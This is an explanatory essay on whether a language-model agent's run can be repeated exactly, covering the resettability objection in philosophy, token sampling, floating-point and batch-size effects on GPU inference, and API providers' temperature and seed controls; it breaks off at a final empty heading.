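# How exactly can a language-model agent's run be repeated? Inference nondeterminism, changing environments and the resettability objection

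## The objection and what "the same run" can mean

A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model, a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. The program gives the model a task, carries out the commands in its reply, such as running tests or opening a file, adds the results to the text and calls the model again, until the model replies without a command. Since an agent consists of files and running programs, an engineer can save a copy of all of it, restore the copy later and start the agent again from the same point, which nobody can do with a person or a dog.

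Some philosophers and AI researchers think this difference matters for what agents are. They argue that a being that can always be reset never faces an irreversible event, and so lacks something that living things have. This argument, the resettability objection, rests partly on the claim that an engineer can run an agent twice and get the same run. But the same model often produces different text when asked the same question twice, even with random sampling switched off, and an agent also depends on web pages, software packages and clocks that change between runs.

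### The argument, premise by premise

The writers who press the objection use different vocabularies and stress different steps. Put together, their versions give an argument with five premises.

1. Embodied beings face irreversible events: some of what happens to them, death above all, nobody can undo.
2. Something important depends on facing such events. For some writers it is commitment, for others care or agency itself.
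3. An operator can restore a language-model agent to an earlier state.
4. From that state, the operator can repeat the agent's run identically.
5. An agent that an operator can restore and repeat in this way does not face irreversible events.

Conclusion: a language-model agent does not face irreversible events, and it lacks whatever depends on facing them.

Premise 4 is the factual claim in doubt. Premise 3 is also a factual claim, but a much safer one, at least for the agent's own files and conversation.

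In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) explain the first premise by treating irreversibility as a matter of degree, proportional to the time and energy needed to undo a change. Taking the lid off a glass jar is much easier to reverse than smashing the jar. Death is the extreme case, because the agent can do nothing more and no outside reset can bring it back. They call an agent mortal if it has to take such states into account. Programs trained by trial and error in the usual way are not mortal in this sense, because the trainer resets them and their surroundings whenever an episode ends.

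*Time Without Death* (Liu, 2026) argues that resettability matters, using the example of a child at a grandparent's funeral. The child learns what people do about death, and the lesson has force because the child will die too. A machine can learn the same behaviour, but it does not face that end itself while an operator can roll it back. Liu also had simple programs play a trust game, in which they learned a value for each move. When moves were final, players invested at a rate of about 0.95 and honoured nearly every commitment. When a player could roll a move back, investment fell to about 0.05. The players were not language models, so the result shows how a rollback option changes the incentives in that game but leaves open how a language-model agent would play it.

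Other writers describe this dependence as precariousness, meaning that a thing can cease to exist and that its survival depends partly on what it does. In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) treat precariousness as one of three tests for agency in language, along with having a continuing body and taking part in a mutual exchange. They find that chat models without memory fail all three. They then built an artificial agent with a simulated body that could wear out. When damage to the body persisted, the agent's choice of words affected the future of that same life. When the experimenters reset the body, the agent's words still influenced its partner but no longer affected its own survival. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about ChatGPT, which it says operates without precariousness.

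The fifth premise has a weakness that Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, noticed in an earlier version of his own argument. A saved copy that nobody uses, and that the agent has no information about, does not change the agent's behaviour, so on his account the possibility of a reset makes no observable difference by itself. Brunet therefore weakened his claim from a theorem to a conjecture with three conditions. The agent must have information about whether its operator can revert it, that information must affect its behaviour, and events must have lasting consequences for goals or resources that the agent consults.

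The writers also differ on how much of premises 3 and 4 their arguments need. Liu asks whether any outside party can exempt an agent from its fate. For present machines, an operator can, by saving and restoring their state. Liu does not require the second run to match the first. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, does not separate restoring a state from reproducing a run when he calls AI "rewindable and repeatable and reproducible".

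### One run, step by step

To say whether a run repeats, one first has to say what a run consists of. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary, describe an agent as a state machine: a system that moves from one complete description of its situation to the next. One round of the agent's work, round r, goes

Sᵣ → Yᵣ → Aᵣ → Oᵣ → Sᵣ₊₁

Here S is the state, Y is the text the model generates, A is the action the program extracts from that text, and O is the observation that comes back. The state consists of the user's goal, the conversation so far, any memory or retrieved documents, the available tools, and the environment, which includes files, databases, web pages, the clock and other people's actions.

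Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for its coding agent, has an example small enough to follow through the notation. The user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a file of program code. From the state S₁ the program assembles the context, the exact text that it will send to the model. The context is narrower than the state: auth.ts already sits on the disk, but none of its contents reach the model until some command reads them. The model then generates Y₁, a string of tokens, the words and word fragments in which it handles text. In this case the tokens spell out a request to run the project's tests. The program parses the request into an action:

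A₁ = Parse(Y₁)

It runs the command and collects the result, three failures. Hydari and Iqbal write this step as

O₁ = ℰ(A₁; E₁)

where E₁ is the environment at that moment, so that the same action can bring back a different observation on a different day. The program then forms the next state, S₂ = Update(S₁, Y₁, A₁, O₁), with the test output now part of the conversation. In the second round the agent opens auth.ts and the file of tests. In the third it edits auth.ts and runs the tests again, and all three pass. A last message with no command in it ends the loop.

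Differences between two runs of this agent can arise at every arrow. Hydari and Iqbal sort them into six layers. The outermost layer is the consequence for a business or its customers, which combines the effects of the other five layers and adds no new source of difference. The table applies those five to the bug fix.

| Where variation enters | How it could look in the bug fix | What would hold it still |
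|---|---|---|
| Building the context | The program lists its tools in another order, or a memory file has changed since yesterday | Saving the assembled text and sending it again |
| Model computation and serving | The provider has updated the model, or the server processes the request beside different neighbours and the scores shift slightly | Control over the model version and the servers |
| Choosing tokens | A random draw falls differently and the agent searches the folder before it opens the file | A fixed seed, or no random draws |
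| Parsing and control | A malformed command triggers a retry, or a time limit cuts the tests short | The same parser, retry rules and timing |
| Tools and environment | A package has a new release, or a test depends on today's date | Saved copies, stand-ins for live services, recorded results |

The first row is easy to underrate because the user sees only the sentence they typed. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what OpenAI's coding agent Codex puts before that sentence: general instructions, tool definitions, a description of what the agent may touch, the user's standing instructions gathered from several places, and the names of the current folder and command shell. Running the agent in a fresh copy of the project under a new folder name therefore changes the model's input. An early version of Codex also listed certain external tools in an inconsistent order, so two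 sessions could begin with different prompts even if the user had done nothing differently. The bug showed up as wasted computation, because the service can reuse earlier work only when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text.

The loop also carries every difference forward. Test programs commonly print how long the tests took. If the first round reports 1.31 seconds on one run and 1.29 on the next, the second model call receives a different context, even though the code and the random draws have been the same so far.

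### How a token gets chosen

Inside a model call, the model produces its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands. A separate procedure, the decoder, turns the scores into a choice. It first converts them into probabilities with the softmax formula:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

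Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which controls how strongly the procedure favours high scores. Suppose that after the test failures only two tokens are candidates. One begins the command Read, which opens a file, and scores 2.0. The other begins Grep, which searches a folder for a phrase, and scores 1.9. At temperature 1 the exponentials are about 7.39 and 6.69, so Read has a probability of 52.5% and Grep 47.5%. At temperature 0.1, dividing the scores by 0.1 gives 20 and 19, and the probabilities become about 73% and 27%. At temperature 0.01 the probability of Read is more than 99.99%. With two tokens, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores divided by the temperature. The gap between the two highest-scoring tokens, here 0.1, is called the margin.

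Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score, so it uses no random numbers. People call it temperature zero, but the temperature formula would divide by zero at that setting, so software handles it as a special case. If two tokens tie exactly, a fixed rule picks one, typically the one with the lower position in the vocabulary. Greedy decoding will pick Read on every run as long as Read has the highest score. However, computers round the results of arithmetic, and the scores can shift slightly from one run to another, so a different token can score highest if Read's lead is small enough.

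The alternative is sampling. The decoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. At temperature 1, Read gets the segment from 0 to 0.525 and Grep gets the rest. The decoder then draws a random number u from the interval and selects the token whose segment contains it. If u is 0.60, it selects Grep. At temperature 0.1, the boundary moves to 0.731, so the decoder selects Read for the same u.

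The draws look random but come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces a long list of numbers from a starting value, the seed. The same seed gives the same list every time. Hydari and Iqbal express the consequence in two lines. With the generator left open, the model's text is a sample from a distribution:

Yᵣ ~ D(P(· | Sᵣ))

where P stands for the model's probabilities given the state and D for the decoding procedure. With the generator's internal state Rᵣ fixed as well, chance drops out and the text is a function of its inputs:

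Yᵣ = D(P(· | Sᵣ), Rᵣ)

Two copies of a model with the same weights (the numbers fixed in training), context, decoder and seed generate the same tokens. This follows by induction over tokens. Equal contexts give equal logits and therefore equal probabilities, and equal generator states give the same draw u, so both copies select the same token. Both append it and their generators advance by the same amount, so their contexts and generator states remain equal and the argument applies again to the next token.

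The induction depends on two conditions. The copies must use up their random draws in step, since one extra draw by either copy shifts all its later draws. Equal contexts must also give equal logits, which Hydari and Iqbal assume but do not prove. In their script, two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, each generate forty tokens at temperature 0.8 from the same seed, and all forty should match. The script runs on an ordinary processor with fixed software versions, and they warn that a graphics chip or a different library version may break the match. It confirms the logic of the induction under favorable conditions, but a commercial service handling many users' requests at once is a harder case.

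### Five grades of sameness

"The same run" can therefore mean several things. Hydari and Iqbal keep apart the levels of tokens, actions and final consequences. With a stricter standard above those levels and a statistical one beside them, there are five grades:

- Bitwise identical numbers: every number computed in the second run equals its counterpart in the first, in every bit.
- Identical tokens: the model's outputs match piece by piece, whatever the numbers behind them.
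- Identical actions: the commands that the program reads out of the text match, in the same order.
- Identical outcome: the run ends in the same result by some stated standard, such as all three tests passing.
- Identical probability distribution: every possible run has the same chance of happening, though any two actual runs may differ.

Each of the first four meanings implies the next under a certain condition. Bitwise identical numbers imply identical tokens if the random draws are included in those numbers. Identical tokens imply identical actions if the surrounding program parses, retries and times out in the same way. Identical actions imply an identical outcome only if the environment responds in the same way. For example, the same edit to auth.ts can pass its tests on Monday and fail them on Tuesday because a package the tests use changed overnight.

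The converse of each of these implications is false. Greedy decoding returns the same token whether Read scores 2.0 or 2.0000001. An agent can write two different explanations and then issue the same command, or make two different edits that both repair the fault. A whole run is also harder to match than a single model call, because tool results become part of the context for the next call. If the test program prints a different time, the numbers inside the model differ from that point on, even when every token the model generates is the same.

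The ladder does not include the model's probability distribution. If two runs agree in every bit, the model assigned the same probabilities at the points they passed through, but their match is no evidence about paths that neither run took. An agent whose distribution is perfectly stable will still produce different runs unless nothing in its choice of tokens is left to chance. If it chooses Read with probability 52.5% and Grep with probability 47.5%, two independent runs agree about half the time. Over ten such choices, only about one pair of runs in a thousand would match throughout.

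For some purposes, the distribution is still the grade that matters. Brunet, who writes about software clones of particular people, argues that a good clone should match the range of responses the person might have given rather than one recorded sequence, since the person would not have repeated that sequence either. Where variation is expected, Hydari and Iqbal similarly advise companies that run agents to measure success rates and the points at which runs diverge, because a single run is often too little evidence.

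### Restoring, rerunning and replaying

People use "run it again" for operations that match the first run at different grades. A rerun executes the agent again from the same starting state, with the model and the tools live. It may match the first run at any of the five grades or at none, and which one has to be found by experiment.

A snapshot is a saved copy of a machine's or program's state that an operator can restore later. Restoring it fixes where the next run starts but not how that run continues, and it brings back only what the snapshot contains. *L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents in which an operator can rewind an agent to an earlier turn or fork a new agent from any point in its history. Rewinding restores files that the agent changed through actions the system had logged for undoing. It doesn't remove code the agent has already sent to another server or undo the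 effects of its web requests.

A conversation without tools comes much closer to what the objection assumes. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, points out that an operator can pause a chat model between two tokens for any length of time without changing its eventual output, and that a user can return to an earlier point in a conversation and take it down another branch. He contrasts this with a cook, whose pan would boil over during the pause. His discussion sets aside tool use, which puts an agent partly in the cook's position. While the agent waits, a login can expire or a colleague can edit the file it was about to change. An agent's own actions can also close off options during a run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a file and can no longer open it, but adds that the agent has no physical stakes in the loss.

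Matching behaviour does not settle whether a restored agent is the same individual, either. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (Khadangi, 2026) compared live model states with copies of them and found that they behaved identically when both received the same random draws. Khadangi still counts the copy and the continuing process as distinct, because the copy did not live through the consequences of its earlier choices. He built that distinction into the protocol, so the experiment shows that behaviour cannot reveal it, but not whether it matters.

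A replay from a record steps through a logged run using the stored model outputs and tool results instead of new ones, so the tokens and actions necessarily match the original. A replay of the bug fix would show the same edit and the same three passing tests even if Anthropic had since withdrawn the model and the test file had been deleted.

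## First view: the computation repeats exactly if all its inputs are known

Two copies of a model with the same seed generate the same text only if they compute the same logits from the same context, which Hydari and Iqbal assume. Deployed language models often seem to violate this condition. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues sent a model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. Many people conclude that GPUs, the chips that run most language models, are inherently slightly random.

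He and his colleagues disagree, as do several later groups of researchers. They hold that a GPU returns exactly the same numbers whenever it does the same work, and that answers vary because the work varies in ways that users cannot see and servers rarely log. They think the biggest hidden influence is which other requests the server is processing at the same time.

### Why the order of addition matters

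Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the decimal point. A format that keeps three digits, for example, can exactly store 3450 as 3.45 × 10³ and 0.486 as 4.86 × 10⁻¹. The sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, which needs five digits, so the computer rounds it to 1250.

This rounding makes a sum depend on how the numbers are grouped. Take 1230, 4 and 4, whose exact sum is 1238:

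(1230 + 4) + 4 → 1234 rounds to 1230, and adding 4 gives 1234 again, which rounds to 1230.

1230 + (4 + 4) → 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240.

Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, so the result can depend on how the numbers are grouped. Thinking Machines Lab added four positive numbers and their negatives in 10,000 random orders. The exact total is always zero, but the computer produced 102 different totals.

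Many language models run in bf16, a 16-bit format that holds between two and three significant decimal digits, so the three-digit example is close to real conditions. GPUs usually keep a running total in a more precise 32-bit format and round it to bf16 when they store the result. This rounding removes many small differences in the total, but not all of them.

### How a GPU adds many numbers at once

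A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. Each number in the product is a sum, often of thousands of terms. Such a sum is a reduction, a step that combines many numbers into one, and the order in which the kernel adds the terms is the reduction order. A GPU has many cores that work simultaneously (132 in NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre chip), so a kernel can split a long sum among several of them and combine the partial results afterwards.

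According to NVIDIA, its library by default groups the numbers the same way for addition on every run, whichever thread finishes first. Each thread, the smallest unit of work, adds up its share of the numbers. Threads then combine their totals within a small group, the groups combine theirs within a block, and a second kernel adds up the block totals.

In the three-digit format, dividing a sum among cores can change the result. For example, the exact sum of 1230, 4, 4 and 4 is 1242. One core that adds them in order rounds back to 1230 after every step. If two cores take two numbers each, one gets 1230 and the other gets 8, and their total of 1238 rounds to 1240. A kernel that always uses one core will return 1230 on every run, and one that always uses two will return 1240, so both are deterministic even though their results differ.

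Kernels can also use atomic addition, in which each core adds its number to a shared total as soon as it is ready. The hardware ensures that no addition is lost but does not fix their order, so the same kernel can return different results from the same numbers. If four cores hold one number each and the core with 1230 finishes first, the total ends at 1230. If that core finishes last, the other three numbers have already added up to 12, and the total ends at 1240.

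### The popular explanation and its flaw

The usual explanation for varying answers combines two of these facts. Floating-point sums depend on the order of addition, and GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order, so the logits differ slightly each time. The programmer Simon Willison had accepted this explanation, as had many others, but Willison (2025) called the lab's case against it convincing.

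Thinking Machines Lab tested the account with a short program that fills two 2,048 by 2,048 matrices with random bf16 numbers and multiplies them on a GPU. The program then repeats the multiplication 1,000 times and subtracts the first result from each new one. The difference is exactly zero every time. The test involves both rounding and thousands of simultaneous threads, so the two together cannot be enough to produce variation.

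The popular account also requires atomic addition, but a typical forward pass, the computation that takes a model from its context to the next logits, contains none. Kernel writers have two ways to avoid it. Often there are enough separate sums to keep every core busy. With 500 lists to add up, for example, each core can take whole lists, so no two cores share a total. If a single list of 100 numbers must be divided, five cores can add 20 numbers each, and one further step can combine the five totals in a fixed order. Neither method slows most neural-network operations much.

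*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, also found no atomic reductions in the forward pass, and noted that most kernels use the same reduction order for all inputs of the same shape. In the *cuBLAS* manual (2026), NVIDIA promises that its main matrix library will produce the same bits on every run if the chip architecture, number of cores and software version stay the same. NVIDIA adds that when the library splits a long sum, it combines the parts deterministically.

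The lab sums up the situation in four statements that look contradictory and are all true:

1. Some GPU kernels can return different results from identical inputs.
2. Every kernel in a language model's forward pass returns the same result each time.
3. A server's forward pass as a whole can therefore count as deterministic.
4. For anyone using that server, the results are nondeterministic.

Some kernels can give different results when run twice on the same input. PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library, lists one that adds values into chosen positions of an array, but a standard forward pass does not depend on such kernels. A user who sends the same request twice can get different outputs even if the server's computation repeats exactly, because the request is only part of the server's input. That input is everything the server is processing at that moment, including other people's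 requests, so it changes when those requests change.

### Why other requests change the numbers

Servers process many requests together in a batch, because a GPU runs much faster on one large job than on many small ones. The batch size changes as requests arrive and finish. Mathematically, this should not affect the result for any one request, because each row of a matrix product depends only on the corresponding row of the first matrix.

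On a GPU, the result for one row of a matrix can depend on how many rows are multiplied together. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the first row of a matrix by a second matrix, then multiplied all 2,048 rows by it and took the first row of the result. The two results differed by as much as 1,669.25. The gap is so large because the numbers in the test range from −1,000 to 1,000 and their products largely cancel, which magnifies rounding error. Running the script again on the same GPU and software gives the same gap.

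The lab therefore separates two properties. A kernel has run-to-run determinism if it returns the same bits whenever it gets the same inputs. It has batch invariance if its result for one request does not depend on how many other requests it processes at the same time. Common matrix kernels have run-to-run determinism but lack batch invariance.

They lack it because they divide work differently depending on its size. Suppose a kernel has to produce a result of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers and works in tiles of 128 by 128, with one core to a tile. That makes 64 tiles, so about half of an H100's cores would be idle. To use them, the library can split each sum in two and give the halves to different cores, which is called split-K. A larger batch makes enough tiles to occupy every core, so the library doesn't need to split the sums. In the three-digit example, the request would get 1240 when the server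 is quiet and 1230 when it is busy.

The way the server splits up a single request can have the same effect. For attention, the operation through which each token draws on earlier ones, the server stores values for tokens it has already processed. The lab gives the example of a kernel that processes tokens in blocks of 32, with 80 tokens stored and 48 new ones. If the kernel handles the two sets separately, it needs five blocks, three for the stored tokens and two for the new ones. If it handles all 128 tokens together, it needs only four, and the additions are grouped differently.

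A request's position in the batch usually doesn't affect its output, provided the batch size stays the same. Gond and colleagues list one exception. When several GPUs share a model and add up their partial results by passing the sums around in a ring, both the batch size and the request's position can change the output.

The batch size depends on how many people are using the server at that moment, and no single user can see or control it. Setting a seed does not prevent the variation, because it fixes the random draws but not the logits. The lab expects the same variation from servers that use CPUs or Google's TPUs instead of GPUs. Engineers can write kernels that add in the same order at every batch size, but these are slower, and most servers do not use them.

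### Five things to record

If this account is right, someone who knows all the inputs should be able to reproduce a forward pass to the last bit without special kernels. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested this on rented GPUs, using unmodified copies of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two popular programs for running language models, with no determinism settings switched on. It compared the models' final probabilities and, where the software allowed it, values from inside the network. Two runs counted as equal only if the distance between their sets of numbers was exactly zero. In tests of text generation, every run received the same tokens, so that an early difference between runs could not change the inputs to later steps.

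The runs were identical when they shared the type of GPU, the software versions, the number format of the weights, the kernels, the division of the model among GPUs and the batch size. This held for ten repeats on each of seven GPU products with one model, and for several larger models with contexts of about 120,000 tokens. Changing one condition at a time showed which ones mattered.

| What changed between runs | Effect on the numbers |
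|---|---|
| Another physical card of the same type | None |
| Another product built on the same chip architecture, such as H100 and H200 | None |
| A different chip architecture, such as A100 and H100 | Always different |
| NVIDIA's software toolkit, version 12.8 to 12.9, on an A100 | None |
| The same toolkit, version 11.8 to 12.1 | Internal values differ by 1–5% |
| Number of requests in the batch | Usually different, but some sizes give identical results |
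| Words in the other requests, at the same lengths | None |

Chip makers switch off defective cores before they sell a chip, so two cards of the same type may have different working parts. Cankaya found that they still produce the same bits, which rules out one possible source of real randomness. Batch size had a smaller effect than number format, the choice of attention code or the type of GPU. It causes trouble because it changes from one forward pass to the next, while the others stay the same unless the server's configuration changes.

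From these tests Cankaya drew up a list of five things that someone must record to reproduce a run later:

1. the type of GPU;
2. the exact weights, in the number format the server used;
3. how the server divided the model among GPUs, both for reading the prompt and for generating the answer;
4. the versions of the software, including any custom kernels;
5. the batch size at each forward pass.

The list covers only the arithmetic, so a run with random sampling also needs its seed and sampling settings. The first four items hardly change. The fifth is one whole number for each generated token. An agent that makes 40 model calls and gets 500 tokens from each would need about 20,000 of these numbers, which fit in a small file.

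Logging one number per pass is sometimes not enough. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) used standard kernels and kept the number of requests in a batch fixed, changing only which requests accompanied the one under test. Under ordinary batching, which pads every prompt to the length of the longest, the tested request produced the same tokens in 52.59% of pairs of runs. When they also fixed the padded length, so that the kernels always received data of the same shape, every pair matched, including the exact bits of the 20 highest logits. The experiment strongly supports the view that hidden inputs cause the variation, but it also shows that the lengths of the other requests can be among those inputs. Cankaya similarly notes that if a server reads some prompts while generating answers to others, its log must also record the length and stage of every request in the batch.

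Engineers at a company that sells verifiable AI services reached the same result on a larger scale. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) report that all 10,000 runs on two separate H100 machines matched bit for bit. Runs on an A100 never matched runs on an H100, though the logits differed by only about one part in ten million. The engineers wrote some of their own kernels to fix the reduction order, so their result is weaker evidence than Cankaya's about the software most people use.

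### Predicting a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the GPU on an ordinary processor. If the GPU's rounding were at all random, no such program could predict it. The program has to reproduce three kinds of detail.

The first is the circuitry for multiplying matrices. On an A100, each basic unit lines up eight products and a running total within a window of 26 binary digits, drops whatever falls outside it, adds the rest as whole numbers and cuts the result down to 32 bits. The second is the GPU's shortcut for functions such as square roots and exponentials, which gives slightly different results from the official standard. Cankaya ran the hardware on every possible 32-bit input and saved the results in tables. The table for exponentials alone is four gigabytes.

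The reduction order in the software was harder to reproduce. NVIDIA's library chooses among many kernels according to the shape of the matrices, and Cankaya found no obvious pattern in its choices. The emulator therefore looks up the kernel for each shape in a catalogue made once for each type of GPU. The compiler also affected the results, because it sometimes merges a multiplication and an addition into a single step that rounds once instead of twice.

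The emulator reproduced, bit for bit, the feed-forward part of a layer in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as computed on four types of GPU (A100, L40, L40S and H100). For the attention part, it matched all 71 million intermediate values that Cankaya checked on a 4,000-token text. It also matched a complete forward pass through all 36 layers on an A100. These results make hidden randomness in the ordinary kernels very unlikely, because a program running without a GPU correctly predicted every rounding step.

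Most of the tests covered separate blocks of one small model, and none covered a long generated answer or an agent's whole run. On an H100 with very short texts, NVIDIA's library sometimes switches to a family of proprietary kernels that Cankaya could not imitate. With a text of 100 tokens, 37.9% of the values then differed in one step of the feed-forward block. The emulator does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts and include most of the largest current models. Cankaya argues that these models need no new kinds of arithmetic. The work covers only running models on NVIDIA chips. Training is harder to repeat because some of its kernels use atomic additions.

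### Kernels that really do vary

In Cankaya's tests, a few models failed to repeat even with everything fixed. All of them stored their weights as low-precision whole numbers, a form of quantization that saves memory. The GPU has to convert these to floating-point numbers before multiplying, and one vLLM kernel that does this uses atomic additions.

The clearest case was Qwen3-8B in a quantized format called GPTQ. The model gave identical results each time with Marlin, vLLM's faster kernel for this format. With Marlin switched off, vLLM used an older kernel, and the probabilities varied from run to run. Cankaya found the atomic additions in that kernel's source code. Since the same quantized model repeats with one kernel and not the other, the cause lies in the kernel rather than in quantization itself. The large model Kimi-K2-Thinking varied for a related reason. Cankaya's main result is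 accordingly that runs repeat if no kernel uses atomic additions on floating-point numbers.

Qi and colleagues found an exception unrelated to quantization. They ran Qwen3-8B on an H100, one prompt at a time with greedy decoding, using the default attention code from NVIDIA's cuDNN library. In one setup, four runs of the same prompt gave two different texts. At the 280th token, one logit had changed from 24.625 to 24.5, the smallest change bf16 can represent at that size, and this put another token first. When the researchers switched to different attention code, all the runs matched. They did not determine what cuDNN was doing differently. Thinking Machines Lab's claim that every kernel in the forward pass repeats is therefore too broad for today's software. An engineer can use recorded software versions to identify which kernels ran, but the only way to find out whether those kernels repeat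 is to run them several times.

NVIDIA's own promise does not hold when a program sends the GPU several independent streams of work at once, because the library may then choose different kernels to save time. Programmers can prevent this with a setting. Hardware faults can also change results. Alves and colleagues traced some of their early mismatches to faulty memory, which they dealt with by turning on error correction.

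### What goes unrecorded

Lu and Ni (2026), in *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, point to another input that a log of batch sizes would miss, the selection of kernels. Some software tries several kernels at startup and keeps the fastest, which is called autotuning. When Lu and Ni reran a model with the same saved selection, the results were bit-identical. A different selection changed the model's probabilities by about as much as dividing the model among several GPUs did. With the selection fixed, however, batch size barely mattered, and 99.3% of the token probabilities agreed between batches of 8 and 256 texts.

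This is compatible with the lab's claim that batch size is the main cause, because the two groups measured different things. Lu and Ni gave the model finished texts to score, so each pass could handle many tokens at once. Cankaya found that batch size stops affecting such scoring once a text is longer than about 4,000 tokens, because the library then uses the same kernel whatever the batch size. When a model generates text, each request normally adds only one token per pass, so a few more requests can change the kernel. Batch size is therefore the most likely reason that one running server gives different answers an hour apart. Autotuning can cause differences between two servers, or between runs on the same server before and after a restart. Cankaya's fourth item would have to include the kernel selection as well as the software versions.

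According to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), fixing the batch shape does not guarantee an exact replay, because scheduling, precision settings and other operations can also change the arithmetic, and exact reproduction needs a fuller record of how the server ran.

Without that record, it is difficult to work backwards from the result. If a batch could have held anywhere from 1 to 16 requests at each pass, a 500-token answer has 16⁵⁰⁰ possible histories. If the server saved the logits, an engineer with the same type of GPU could try the sizes one pass at a time until the bits matched, in at most about 8,000 attempts. If only the text survives, most sizes will give the right token at most steps, so the engineer can learn little from matching tokens about which size the server used.

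Cankaya's measurements suggest that shortcuts will not work either. When an H100 repeated work first done on an A100, the difference between the chips hid the effect of batch size. The mismatch was only 1.03 to 1.08 times as large with a wrong batch size as with the right one. Processing the finished answer in a single pass on the A100 is much faster than generating it again token by token, but it did not reveal the original batch size.

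An operator who runs the servers and keeps these records can therefore repeat a model's computation exactly, as the resettability objection assumes. Customers of a commercial service usually cannot, because the provider does not tell them which requests shared a batch with theirs. The provider may not know either, and once a server has discarded its batch sizes, the computation may be impossible to recover even though every step was deterministic.

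## Second view: identical reruns are an idealization

Most people who run agents are customers of this kind. They write or install the program around the model, but the model runs on computers owned by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or a reseller, and the agent sends it requests through an API. On the second view, this makes an exactly repeated run an idealization, like the frictionless surface in a physics exercise. Engineers can come close to it in a laboratory, but the agents people use run under other conditions.

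The argument doesn't depend on GPUs being random. Someone who holds this view can accept all of Cankaya's results and still object that a customer controls none of the five items on his list. The provider picks the chips, how the model is divided among them, the software and the number format, and the batch size depends on other customers' requests.

The provider may hold most of these steady. In April 2024, when users complained that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a statement Willison republished, that tens of thousands of identical servers were loading the same unchanging model file and running the same software. If the statement was accurate, four of the five items were fixed, although customers could not check this themselves. The fifth item could still vary, because two identical requests could reach different servers, each processing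 a different mix of other users' requests.

Customers can now also reach the same model through more routes. Claude Fable 5.2 is available through Anthropic's own API and through platforms run with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google offers two versions, one managed by Anthropic and one by Google. Customers can't tell from the model's name which chips each route uses. If a move between platforms also changes the chip architecture, the numbers will change too, as they always did in Cankaya's tests.

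### Temperature and seeds

Customers used to have two partial remedies, setting the temperature to zero and fixing the seed. Providers never promised that either would make runs identical, and they have been withdrawing both.

In its 2025 API reference, Anthropic warned that "even with temperature of 0.0, the results will not be fully deterministic". Some of its models since Claude Opus 4.7 do not accept a temperature of 0. Anthropic announced that Opus 4.8, like Opus 4.7, returns an error if a request changes the temperature from its default (1 in the 2025 reference) or changes top-p or top-k, which limit sampling to the most likely tokens.

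The restriction still applies to Anthropic's strongest public model. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* advises leaving out all three settings and offers no seed in their place. Opus 5 has the same restriction, and *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists no change from Opus 5 that lifts it. In August 2026, Anthropic also removed the three settings from the Python methods for calling its models, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*.

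OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the three settings when a request goes to Claude Sonnet 5. A programmer who asks for temperature zero gets an answer as usual, and nothing in the response shows that the setting had no effect.

Without temperature zero or a seed, the model samples its text using random numbers that the customer neither chooses nor sees. Two runs would then usually differ even if the server's arithmetic repeated perfectly. For these models, random sampling is the first obstacle to an identical rerun, and batch size is the second.

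Some older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, still accept the settings. In November 2026 Anthropic said that text from Sonnet 4.6 carries a watermark, a hidden signal that marks it as AI-generated, but that the watermark may be missing if the request changes the temperature. This suggests that the watermark works by affecting which tokens are chosen, which would make it another part of the decoder that customers do not control.

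OpenAI instead offered a seed and a label called the system fingerprint. Each response includes the fingerprint, which identifies the configuration of the servers that produced it. The fingerprint changes if the customer alters the request settings or if OpenAI alters the numerical configuration of its servers. OpenAI says its own changes may happen a few times a year. If the seed, the settings and the fingerprint all match, the outputs "will mostly be identical". Customers can use the fingerprint to see that the configuration has changed, but not to request the old one.

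OpenAI attributes the remaining differences to "the inherent non-determinism of our models". The experiments behind the first view count against that explanation, but the phrase fairly describes what customers experience. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models on its own cloud, says that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match, and that requests allowing longer outputs generally vary more.

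OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed. In 2025, a developer explained in the OpenAI forum thread *Seed parameter use in 4.1 (and reasoning models too?)* that the seed worked only through Chat Completions, the older of the company's two main interfaces. In a later thread, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reported that OpenAI had deprecated it there too, meaning developers should stop relying on it, and that the newer Responses interface had no seed. These users' accounts agree, but they carry less weight than a notice from OpenAI.

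Google keeps more of the old controls. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* still covers temperature and top-p, with the caution that the available settings differ by model. Google's API also accepts a seed. In a 2025 version of the page, Google Cloud listed its settings for controlling "the variability of the response" as preview features, which it supplies "as is" and sometimes with limited support.

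### What a fixed seed achieves in practice

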